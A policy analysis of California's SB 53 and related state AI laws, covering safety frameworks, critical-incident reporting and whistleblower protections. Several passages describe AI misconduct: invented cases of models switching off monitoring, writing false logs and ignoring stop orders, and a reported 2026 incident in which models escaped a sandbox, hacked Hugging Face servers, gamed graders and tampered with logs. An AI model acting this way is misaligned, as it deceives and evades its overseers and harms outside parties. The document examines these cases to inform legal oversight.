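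One reasonable argument for softer promises is that if crossing a threshold is ruinously expensive, the people who measure it have an incentive to find that the model is still below it. A law that punishes broken promises strengthens that incentive. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that strict commitments had put the company under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think it had made unreasonable calls as a result.

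The ban on false statements could also encourage silence. A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* argued that a company's safest course is now to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. A reply said that companies can't avoid it, because the law requires them to publish a framework and risk assessments. This addresses the concern for required documents, but executives can still decline to discuss the risk in interviews and blog posts.

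A voluntary policy is still subject to the law when a company keeps it separate from its legal framework. If the company tells the public that it manages catastrophic risk under the policy and then ignores it, the statement may be misleading. Nobody has tested this in court, and it would not help where a company openly abandons a commitment, as Anthropic did.

Gallagher proposes that someone other than the companies write minimum standards. In American financial reporting, an expert nonprofit writes the accounting rules under the supervision of a federal regulator. Without something similar for AI, she argues, an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its legal framework, because the framework is easy to follow.

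### How outside graders rate the frameworks

Publicly giving companies low scores may also deter them from making weak safety commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

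Aviation is a demanding standard for such a young industry, and the scores involve judgment. Comparing companies with their peers is more informative. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, triple the median. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. None of this violates SB 53, because the law sets no minimum score.

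Seven experts graded companies from A+ to F for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The table compares their grades for safety frameworks with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), which was published in December, just before SB 53 took effect.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
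| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |

Two companies' grades rose, two fell and one stayed the same. The grades average a few experts' opinions, so changes this small are weak evidence about the law's effect. The 2026 edition says all five companies' frameworks are fuller but have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who decides. It also found that every company in the table except xAI had weakened or voided a pledge to pause unilaterally.

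Both studies mainly grade what companies have written. Outsiders have done much less to establish whether companies follow it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to how new most frameworks are, and also to scarce public information and the absence of standardised external audits.

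## Deciding whether an incident must be reported

When something goes wrong with a frontier model, the developer has to decide whether the event is a critical safety incident. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within days, but these laws let it keep its report of any other event private, however alarming the event was.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of event. This summary follows the statute's text as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws:

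1. Theft of or tampering with weights: someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control: a frontier model escapes control, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
4. Deception of the developer: a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

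The harm threshold depends on the type of incident. For incidents involving model weights or loss of control, a single injury is enough, even a minor one. Catastrophic harm, on the most natural reading, requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, because the statute defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. A lawyer might argue that the risk materialises as soon as a model carries out an attack of the listed kind, even if the damage is smaller, but the definition makes this argument weak.

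Legislators added the requirement of death or injury to the first and third items late in the bill's passage, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. This requirement matters most for stolen weights. A developer cannot take back a copied model, the thief may not use it for months, and the developer may never learn that a particular attack relied on it. The law does not require the developer to report the theft until someone is hurt and the developer connects the injury to the theft.

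*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that only deception can be reportable before anyone suffers harm. The deception clause is also the hardest to apply, because SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques" or explain how to measure an increase in catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations has a sensible purpose. Developers deliberately give models opportunities to deceive them, and they would have a reason to test less if every successful deception were reportable.

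New York and Illinois copied all four definitions almost word for word. New York's legislature originally used the term "safety incident", which covered known cases of critical harm and several other kinds of event, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The rewrite removed that wording.

### When the clock starts

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets this as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely occurred. The statute does not define discovery, so a court could instead decide that a developer discovers an incident once the evidence for it is strong enough.

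New York leaves less room for delay. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A developer therefore can't extend the deadline by postponing its formal conclusion. Illinois also allows 72 hours but uses only the reasonable-belief test.

Suppose a developer finds strong evidence at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that its model caused an injury, and its investigators confirm this on 10 March. In New York and Illinois, the report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. In California, it is due on 16 March if finding the evidence counts as discovery, or on 25 March if discovery requires confirmation.

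All three states set a shorter reporting deadline for emergencies. Once a developer learns that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously hurt someone, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. This doesn't have to be the agency that handles ordinary incident reports.

The 24-hour emergency rule has a gap because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If thieves copied a model's weights and seemed about to use them in an attack, lives might be in imminent danger. Read literally, the rule would not apply, because the theft would not yet have injured anyone. A responsible company would call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to, but the AI statutes should state that requirement explicitly.

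### What the report must contain

Each state's reporting form must include four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A company could cover all four items on the statutory list in two sentences: "On 3 May a model in internal use disabled a monitoring tool and wrote false log entries to hide this. We consider this a deceptive attempt to subvert our monitoring that shows increased catastrophic risk." The list does not include the model's name, the cause, the extent of the damage, whether the danger continues, or the company's response.

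A brief report makes some sense when a company has only 72 hours to file and may not know the cause. Under all three laws, the company "may" file an amended report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to, so it can leave a thin first report unchanged.

In California, developers and members of the public report qualifying incidents through the same online portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. If a company decides not to report an event, SB 53 does not require it to tell anyone about that decision.

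### Federal and European rules

A developer may eventually be able to follow a designated federal reporting standard instead of the state's. In California, Cal OES would first have to designate the standard by regulation, and the developer would have to declare that it intended to comply. If the developer then broke the federal standard, it would violate state law.

Cal OES could accept a federal standard, which would spare companies from filing the same information twice. But the federal standard need not require any report to California, so Cal OES could stop receiving incident reports directly. New York avoids this problem by requiring that the state receive copies, but Illinois has no such rule.

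The European Union's AI Act sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Sidhu and colleagues list two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. These deadlines come from Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

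The European definition of a serious incident is broader than the American one in most respects. It includes serious harm to property or the environment, with no billion-dollar threshold, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. But Sidhu and colleagues note that it is based mainly on harm that has already happened. It has no counterpart to SB 53's deception clause, so if a model is caught deceiving its developer before doing any damage, the incident might be reportable in California but not under the European definition.

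### Five invented cases

The table applies the shared American definition to five events, assuming that every model involved is a frontier model and that nothing else relevant happened.

| Event | Must the developer report it? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies a model's weights, and nobody knows what became of them. | No | No known death or injury |
| During ordinary coding work, a model switches off its monitoring and writes false log entries to hide this. | Probably, if the model is dangerous enough | Whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
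| A model running a chemical plant ignores orders to stop and almost releases toxic gas, but an engineer shuts the plant down in time. | No | Loss of control, but no injury |
| A model directing a warehouse robot ignores an order to stop, and the robot breaks a worker's wrist. | Yes | Loss of control causing bodily injury |
| A model acting without human oversight attacks a payments company and causes $900 million in damage. | Probably not | Damage below $1 billion, and no injury |

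The chemical plant case is a near miss, an event that could easily have caused serious harm but did not. The developer has to report the broken wrist but not the gas, which might have killed hundreds of people. Even if the model had lied to the plant's operators, the deception clause would not apply, because it covers only deception of the developer.

The false log entries matter in the coding case because a model that only turns off its monitoring has disobeyed but has not obviously deceived anyone. OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had disabled monitoring, the Associated Press reported, but this does not by itself establish deception. The developer must also judge whether the episode reveals a catastrophic risk, which depends on what the model can do and what systems it can reach.

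In the payments case, whether the developer must report the incident could change as the estimate of the damage changes. The victim has most of the figures, so the developer may not know for weeks whether the total has passed $1 billion. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period would start once the developer had enough information to believe the damage had passed that amount.

### The Hugging Face incident

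In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced their usual safeguards for the test and ran them in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models escaped this environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

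The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own network. Neither account mentions any physical injury or gives a figure for the losses.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The article said the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

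The first part of that explanation is right about three of the four kinds of incident. OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, but that is not reportable without an injury. An autonomous cyberattack is conduct that can qualify as catastrophic harm, but the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion. KQED's summary leaves out the fourth kind, deception, which requires no harm.

The statement about evaluations is too broad because the exclusion appears only in the deception clause. If the escaped models had disrupted a hospital and a patient had died, OpenAI would have had to report the death even though the models were being evaluated.

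Even within the deception clause, the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking. KQED observed that OpenAI told the models to hack but not to break into another company's servers. OpenAI could answer that a hacking test with reduced safeguards encourages a model to defeat any controls it meets. That answer would not cover the events in May and June, when agents had already found ways around restrictions on communication and internet access, because those events happened during training rather than evaluation.

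If the exclusion does not apply, the next question is whether the models deceived OpenAI. A model can break through a barrier without deceiving anyone, but there is also evidence of deception. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes the findings of two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behaviour. The agents spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting cheats, and their methods included attempts to tamper with logs. Tampering with logs looks like a deceptive attempt to subvert monitoring, and the clause does not clearly require the attempt to succeed. The argument is weaker if the logs were only the test's own records.

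The behaviour must also have shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it showed that capable agents could take dangerous actions that no human had directed. After saying this, the company would find it awkward to argue that the incident revealed no additional risk. However, OpenAI's first statement (2026) described the models as pursuing a rather narrow testing goal, and stealing test answers is far less harmful than causing a billion dollars in damage.

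KQED may therefore be right, but the fact that OpenAI was running an evaluation does not settle the matter. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not filing, but the state could reasonably have disagreed, so a cautious company would have filed. The public does not know whether OpenAI did, because incident reports are confidential. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. The Attorney General's lawsuit may not resolve the question either, since its two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance.

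The reporting deadline would also have been hard to determine. OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July and announced the link the next day. If it discovered the incident on 20 July, a report to California would have been due by 4 August. But in late May an internal team had already seen agents reach the internet without permission. Axios reported that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' communications were.

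The company could not have discovered the attack on Hugging Face in May, because it had not happened yet, but it could have discovered the earlier escapes. If any of those escapes had been a critical safety incident, the company would have had to decide whether it discovered the incident when the first team saw the evidence or when someone senior understood it. None of the three laws specifies whose knowledge counts. New York's reasonable-belief test makes it harder for a company to rely on a manager's ignorance, but a company whose teams don't share information could still miss the deadline unintentionally.

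### Where to set the threshold

After the attack became public, 15 states jointly demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The delay was not unusual, as Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* found that AI companies often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

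A duty to report near misses could have given California a warning in May or June, before the attack. Other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Such a system would have plenty to record, since METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

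The obvious cost is noise. Suppose a company's monitoring flags 10,000 unusual actions by its agents in a year, and ten of them are serious warnings. These numbers are invented, but they show what different thresholds would do:

| Threshold | Serious warnings reported | Other reports | Share that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Moderate: catches 80% of serious warnings and 1% of the rest | 8 | about 100 | 7% |
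| Strict: catches 40% of serious warnings and 0.1% of the rest | 4 | about 10 | 29% |

Under the strict threshold, the agency can read every report carefully but never receives six of the ten serious warnings. If the company reports everything, the agency receives all ten but may not notice any of them. The figures also rest on the optimistic assumption that monitoring catches every serious event. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

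A low threshold would also encourage defensive filing. A large developer can be fined for failing to report but not for reporting too much, so its lawyers would have reason to file in doubtful cases. A company that wanted to hide something could bury it among hundreds of trivial reports. And a company that monitors its agents closely finds more near misses, so it could appear more dangerous than a competitor that does little monitoring.

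Much of the difficulty comes from treating every reportable event as an emergency. A state could keep the 72-hour deadline for actual harm and serious deception, and ask for near misses in a periodic summary. It could define near misses by plain facts, such as the theft of weights, an escape from an isolated environment or unauthorised access to someone else's systems. A company can establish those facts more easily than it can decide whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. The internal-use risk summary could include near misses, but the law does not currently require this.

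In September 2026, OpenAI voluntarily published a framework for disclosing incidents in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reported. This threshold is lower than SB 53's, but other developers do not have to adopt it.

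## Reporting as an employee

When a developer hides an incident, or wrongly decides it need not report one, its employees may be the only people who can tell the state. California law protects any employee who reports that the company has broken the law. It also protects a smaller group, whom SB 53 calls *covered employees*, when they report a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken.

### Reporting a breach of the law

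Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is older than SB 53 and applies to every industry. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, an employer may not stop an employee from reporting information to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that it reveals a violation of law. The employer also may not retaliate, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

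Before 2026, this section of the law did little for AI employees who worried about catastrophic risk, because few of the practices that worried them were illegal. SB 53 gave them far more to report by turning safety promises into legal duties. LawAI considers this SB 53's major success on whistleblowing. An employee can now report a large developer that ignores its own framework, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, or leaves required information out of a transparency report, even if the violation doesn't endanger anyone's life.

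The value of this protection depends on what the company has promised. If the framework commits the company to a particular test before every release, an employee can report that it skipped the test, but if the company promised only to consider testing, a skipped test gives the employee no violation to report. Vague frameworks therefore weaken whistleblowing as well as enforcement by the Attorney General.

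Employees may also report a company for failing to file an incident report, but incident reports are confidential, so employees may not know whether the company filed one. According to LawAI, a useful side effect is that companies have a reason to tell their staff what they have reported, to avoid mistaken tips.

### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, added by SB 53, lets a covered employee report that a catastrophic risk has created a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if the company has complied with every rule. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

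A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks a court could read this narrowly, as the few people who work on catastrophic risk, or broadly enough to include much of the company. A difference in definitions gives the broad reading some support. A company must report stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, but under the Labor Code's own definition of a critical safety incident, damage to or loss of property is enough. An engineer who protects the weights from theft could therefore argue that managing such incidents is part of the job.

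The employee may take the concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, complains in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that the law does not specify which Attorney General it means or whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The question about Congress is still open. The ambiguity about the Attorney General matters little, because Section 1107.1 lets covered employees use the state's whistleblower hotline, which California's Attorney General runs, and the US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway.

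Cal OES is not on the list, although it receives the companies' own incident reports. An employee can still report a violation to it under section 1102.5, because it is a government agency, but a covered employee who wants to report a lawful danger has to go elsewhere. Even the Attorney General may be unable to do much about such a danger. According to LawAI, the office has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

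In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Abra Ganz and Karl Koch, who both work on AI whistleblowing, object to how much the law asks of individuals. They point out that a company need not update its published assessment when it discovers a new risk in a released model. An employee who thinks the state should know about it has to risk their career to report it.

### The anonymous channel inside the company

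A large frontier developer must also give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymously reporting violations and catastrophic dangers. Each month, it must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. Since that person may be anonymous, the company needs a system for exchanging messages without revealing the person's name. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

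The quarterly rule makes it harder for a middle manager to bury a complaint, and the monthly updates help an employee decide when to go to the state. But SB 53 does not define what makes a channel "reasonable". LawAI warns that a company could put its in-house lawyers in charge of the channel, even though they owe their duty to the company, not the employee.

Anonymity may also offer little protection in practice. If four people ran the test that a report describes, the company can narrow the search to those four, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid it to try to identify who wrote the report. Even fewer people could have written it if only covered employees can use the channel. LawAI argues that section 1102.5 would protect any employee who used the channel to report a violation, because the report would reach people with authority to investigate. It is less clear whether companies will give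 all employees access.

Filing an internal report requires only "good faith", but protection against retaliation requires "reasonable cause". Suppose a researcher hears a rumour that a model has deceived its monitors, believes it and reports it without looking at the logs. She has used the channel properly. If the company works out who she is and dismisses her, a court might find that she was sincere but had no reasonable cause, and she would lose her claim under section 1107.1. Reasonable cause is not an especially demanding standard, though, and an employee could meet it and still be wrong.

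For reports made outside the company, LawAI finds no requirement that the Attorney General accept anonymous reports or keep a reporter's identity secret. The law does exempt covered employees' reports from public records requests, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must also publish a yearly report on these reports using only anonymised and aggregated information, according to the provision reproduced by Counsel Stack. These rules keep a reporter's name from the public, but an employer may still work it out from an investigator's detailed questions. The yearly report will be an incomplete count of tips, because it need not include those that other employees make under section 1102.5.

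### Three people who know about the same danger

Suppose a large developer finds that its new model gives expert-level help with making a dangerous pathogen. The developer has promised in its framework that outside experts will review such a model before staff use it widely, but the company skips the review, and three people know.

The safety researcher who ran the test is a covered employee, so she can report the skipped review as a violation. Even if the framework had not promised a review, she could report the danger, because a pathogen could plausibly kill more than 50 people.

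A product engineer who heard about the result in a meeting can report the skipped review to the Attorney General, Cal OES or his manager. If the framework had not promised a review, he would probably have no protection, however well he understood the danger, unless he could show that his job included managing such risks. He might still have a violation to report if, for instance, the company had publicly denied finding any serious biological risk. A lawyer would tell him to base his report on the broken promise or the false statement and to mention the pathogen as background.

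The third person is a red-teamer, hired on contract to attack the model and find its flaws. She may know more about the danger than the engineer does, but neither section protects independent contractors. She could argue that she is really an employee, and LawAI thinks this might work for a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period. In *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig also warns employers about the state's broad definition of an employee.

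Section 1102.5 may stop a testing firm from punishing an employee for reporting the developer's violation, since it does not require the violation to be the employer's own. The developer could still stop hiring the firm.

| | Reporting the skipped review | Reporting the danger if no law is broken | Right to use the anonymous channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety researcher** | Protected | Protected | Yes |
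| **Product engineer** | Protected | Probably not protected | Uncertain |
| **Independent red-teamer** | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | No |

### If the company retaliates

An employer rarely admits that it dismissed someone for speaking up. SB 53 therefore shifts the burden of proof to the developer once a covered employee shows that the protected report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

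A dispute at OpenAI shows why the burden of proof matters. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns. An outsider cannot tell who is right. But the shifted burden would help only an employee whose original report qualified for protection. Child-safety concerns about a product would not normally amount to a catastrophic risk, so she would have needed to report a suspected violation of law.

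Covered employees can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would make other covered employees afraid to speak up. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the company loses, the court may order it to pay the employee's legal fees.

Luskin objects that the section never mentions back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, but Greenberg Traurig tells employers that covered employees can seek damages for any harm. Section 1107.1 preserves remedies under other California laws, and Luskin notes that an employee may be able to sue for wrongful discharge. An employee can therefore probably recover damages, but may first have to spend time and money establishing the right to them. Luskin adds that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, so a private arbitrator may decide the dispute instead of a court. An employee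 who prefers to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner generally has one year from the retaliation to file, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with $1 million for a large developer's breach of its transparency duties. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. LawAI concludes that the fine will not deter such a company, though a lawsuit by the employee might.

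### The late amendments

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Legislators removed protection for most of these people between 2 and 5 September 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which compared the versions. Senator Wiener's communications director said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, the newspaper reported in *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details.

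Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that the laboratories had legitimate worries about trade secrets. Trade secrets are a weak reason to exclude contractors, because SB 53 protects disclosures only to authorities and within the company. A protected contractor would still have had no right to give secrets to a journalist or a competitor. The newspaper found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways all cover contractors.

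The exclusion also leaves out some of the best-placed witnesses, because frontier companies frequently use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, as LawAI notes. Ganz and Koch add that outside evaluation organisations do not share the company's conflicting incentives, but a non-disclosure agreement can forbid them to take concerns to a regulator or even to the company's board.

Critics also object to the threshold for reporting a danger that breaks no law. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. A danger that could kill hundreds of people in separate incidents might not qualify either, and a cyberattack that a human directed the model to carry out would not. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which supported an early draft, told the newspaper that an employee would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause.

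She overstates what an employee has to prove, because the statute requires only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. But frightened employees do not want to risk their jobs on an estimate of casualties. Suppose someone at OpenAI had noticed in June 2026 that the company's models could escape their test environment and attack other companies. A covered employee would have needed reason to think that such an attack could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Many people would have found the escape alarming without being sure that it could cause that much harm.

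A covered employee may report a catastrophic danger before it harms anyone, and any employee may report a violation that has harmed nobody. The San Francisco Public Press therefore goes too far when it reports that employees generally have no protection until a safety problem has caused injury or death. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that list determines which employees the law covers. When the newspaper asked Wiener whether the protection applied before or after harm, he said he thought it was both, and the law's text supports that answer.

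### Warning the public instead

SB 53 does not expressly protect an employee who goes to the press or posts a warning online, even if the danger is imminent. Yet the insiders who have most influenced this debate spoke publicly.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024. The company's exit paperwork included a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity if he refused to sign, according to Sayidali and colleagues. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, later told a Senate committee that the agreement also barred people from revealing that they had signed it.

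In June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections, which focus on illegal activity, were insufficient because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (The Markup, 2024) reported that Kokotajlo had also alleged that he witnessed a violation of internal safety protocols. Breaking an internal protocol was not in itself illegal at the time, but it would now violate SB 53 if a large developer had made the protocol part of its framework.

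SB 53 solves only part of the problem with the exit agreements. A frontier developer may no longer enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report to the authorities, but it may still ask departing staff to promise not to criticize it in public. The San Francisco Public Press notes that the law does not mention equity clawbacks. Taking equity from a covered employee because of a protected report would probably count as retaliation, but SB 53 does not expressly protect former employees, who are most likely to face such a threat.

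Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, gave up equity without any such agreement when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post on X warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios that he had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his stock would have vested (Mills (2026), in *Scoop*). The post had over 115 million views within about a day. Within days, leaders of rival laboratories agreed that it was time to slow AI development, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

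Both supporters and critics called Coxon a whistleblower. He rejects the label because he revealed no company secrets and said publicly only what researchers discuss in private. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that competition would eventually push companies to cut corners.

The protected channels would have been of little use to him. He was not alleging a violation, so the Attorney General would have had nothing to enforce, and a general fear about where the industry is heading is probably not a "specific and substantial danger". He had also spent most of his career training models, so a court might not have considered him a covered employee. He was addressing the public and politicians, whereas the legal channels suit someone who knows that a company skipped a particular test or hid a particular incident.

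Some insiders may avoid the official channels because they expect nothing to come of a report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that Koch founded, surveyed employees of frontier laboratories. Ganz and Koch report that every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not give the number of respondents, and people who answer such a survey may be unusually worried, so the result may not represent laboratory staff in general.

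### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York left whistleblower provisions out of the RAISE Act, but its general whistleblower law is in some ways stronger than SB 53. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the danger is not catastrophic. According to LawAI, it covers contractors as well as employees, and a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. If the developer in the pathogen example were in New York, the product engineer and the red-teamer could both report the danger even if the company had broken no law. However, New York's law does not require the internal channel and regular updates that SB 53 does.

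Illinois protects the same group of employees as California, but its framework duty does not begin until 2028. An employee who sees the company ignore its framework in 2027 may therefore have no violation to report under that duty, although a false public statement about catastrophic risk would already be illegal.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, covers contractors and former workers. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation, which LawAI thinks would matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI. Unlike SB 53, the Directive protects some public disclosures, for example when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. But it concerns breaches of EU law, so a worker who fears a danger that breaks no law may get more help from New York's law.

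The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, has opened a whistleblowing channel. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use it if they cannot find experts to report to in the United States. That could be risky for someone who works in California. The AI Office is neither the Attorney General nor a US federal authority, so section 1107.1 would probably not protect the report, and it is uncertain whether section 1102.5 would.

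### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies nationwide, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security without showing that it might kill 50 people or that anyone had broken the law. The Act would probably protect all three people in the pathogen example.

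The bill would also make retaliation easier to challenge. Employers could not use arbitration clauses signed before the dispute to keep a case out of court. A worker would first complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a federal jury after 180 days, as the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains. The bill offers no financial reward for reporting. AIWI supports the bill, but its *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) lists best practices it wants Congress to adopt to close the remaining gaps.

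Congress has not passed the whistleblower bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed 50–46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Grassley then tried in late September to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November. If Congress does not enact it before new members take office in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

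## How well self-reports and tips have worked in other industries

SB 53 is less than a year old, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, so most of the evidence on self-reports and tips comes from older industries. That evidence is patchy, because researchers can estimate what went unreported only when they can compare the reports with another source, such as inspectors' findings or a plant's own logs.

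### Environmental violations

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower fines to companies that disclose their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, the agency waives the punitive part of the fine if a company finds the violation through systematic auditing, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 and meets several other conditions. The company still has to pay back whatever it gained by breaking the rules.

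The EPA pointed to the number of disclosures as proof of success. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared about 3,400 self-disclosed violations with more than 16,000 that the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records, as opposed to violations such as illegal emissions, made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17% of those the EPA found. The telephone company GTE supplied 511 of the 600 violations highlighted in one EPA newsletter, all for failing to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

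Companies were not necessarily hiding their emissions. The policy excludes repeated violations and any that might cause serious harm, so companies had little reason to report their worst violations. Missing forms are also easier to find in an audit than leaks. But a regulator that counted disclosures would have been badly misled about what was going wrong.

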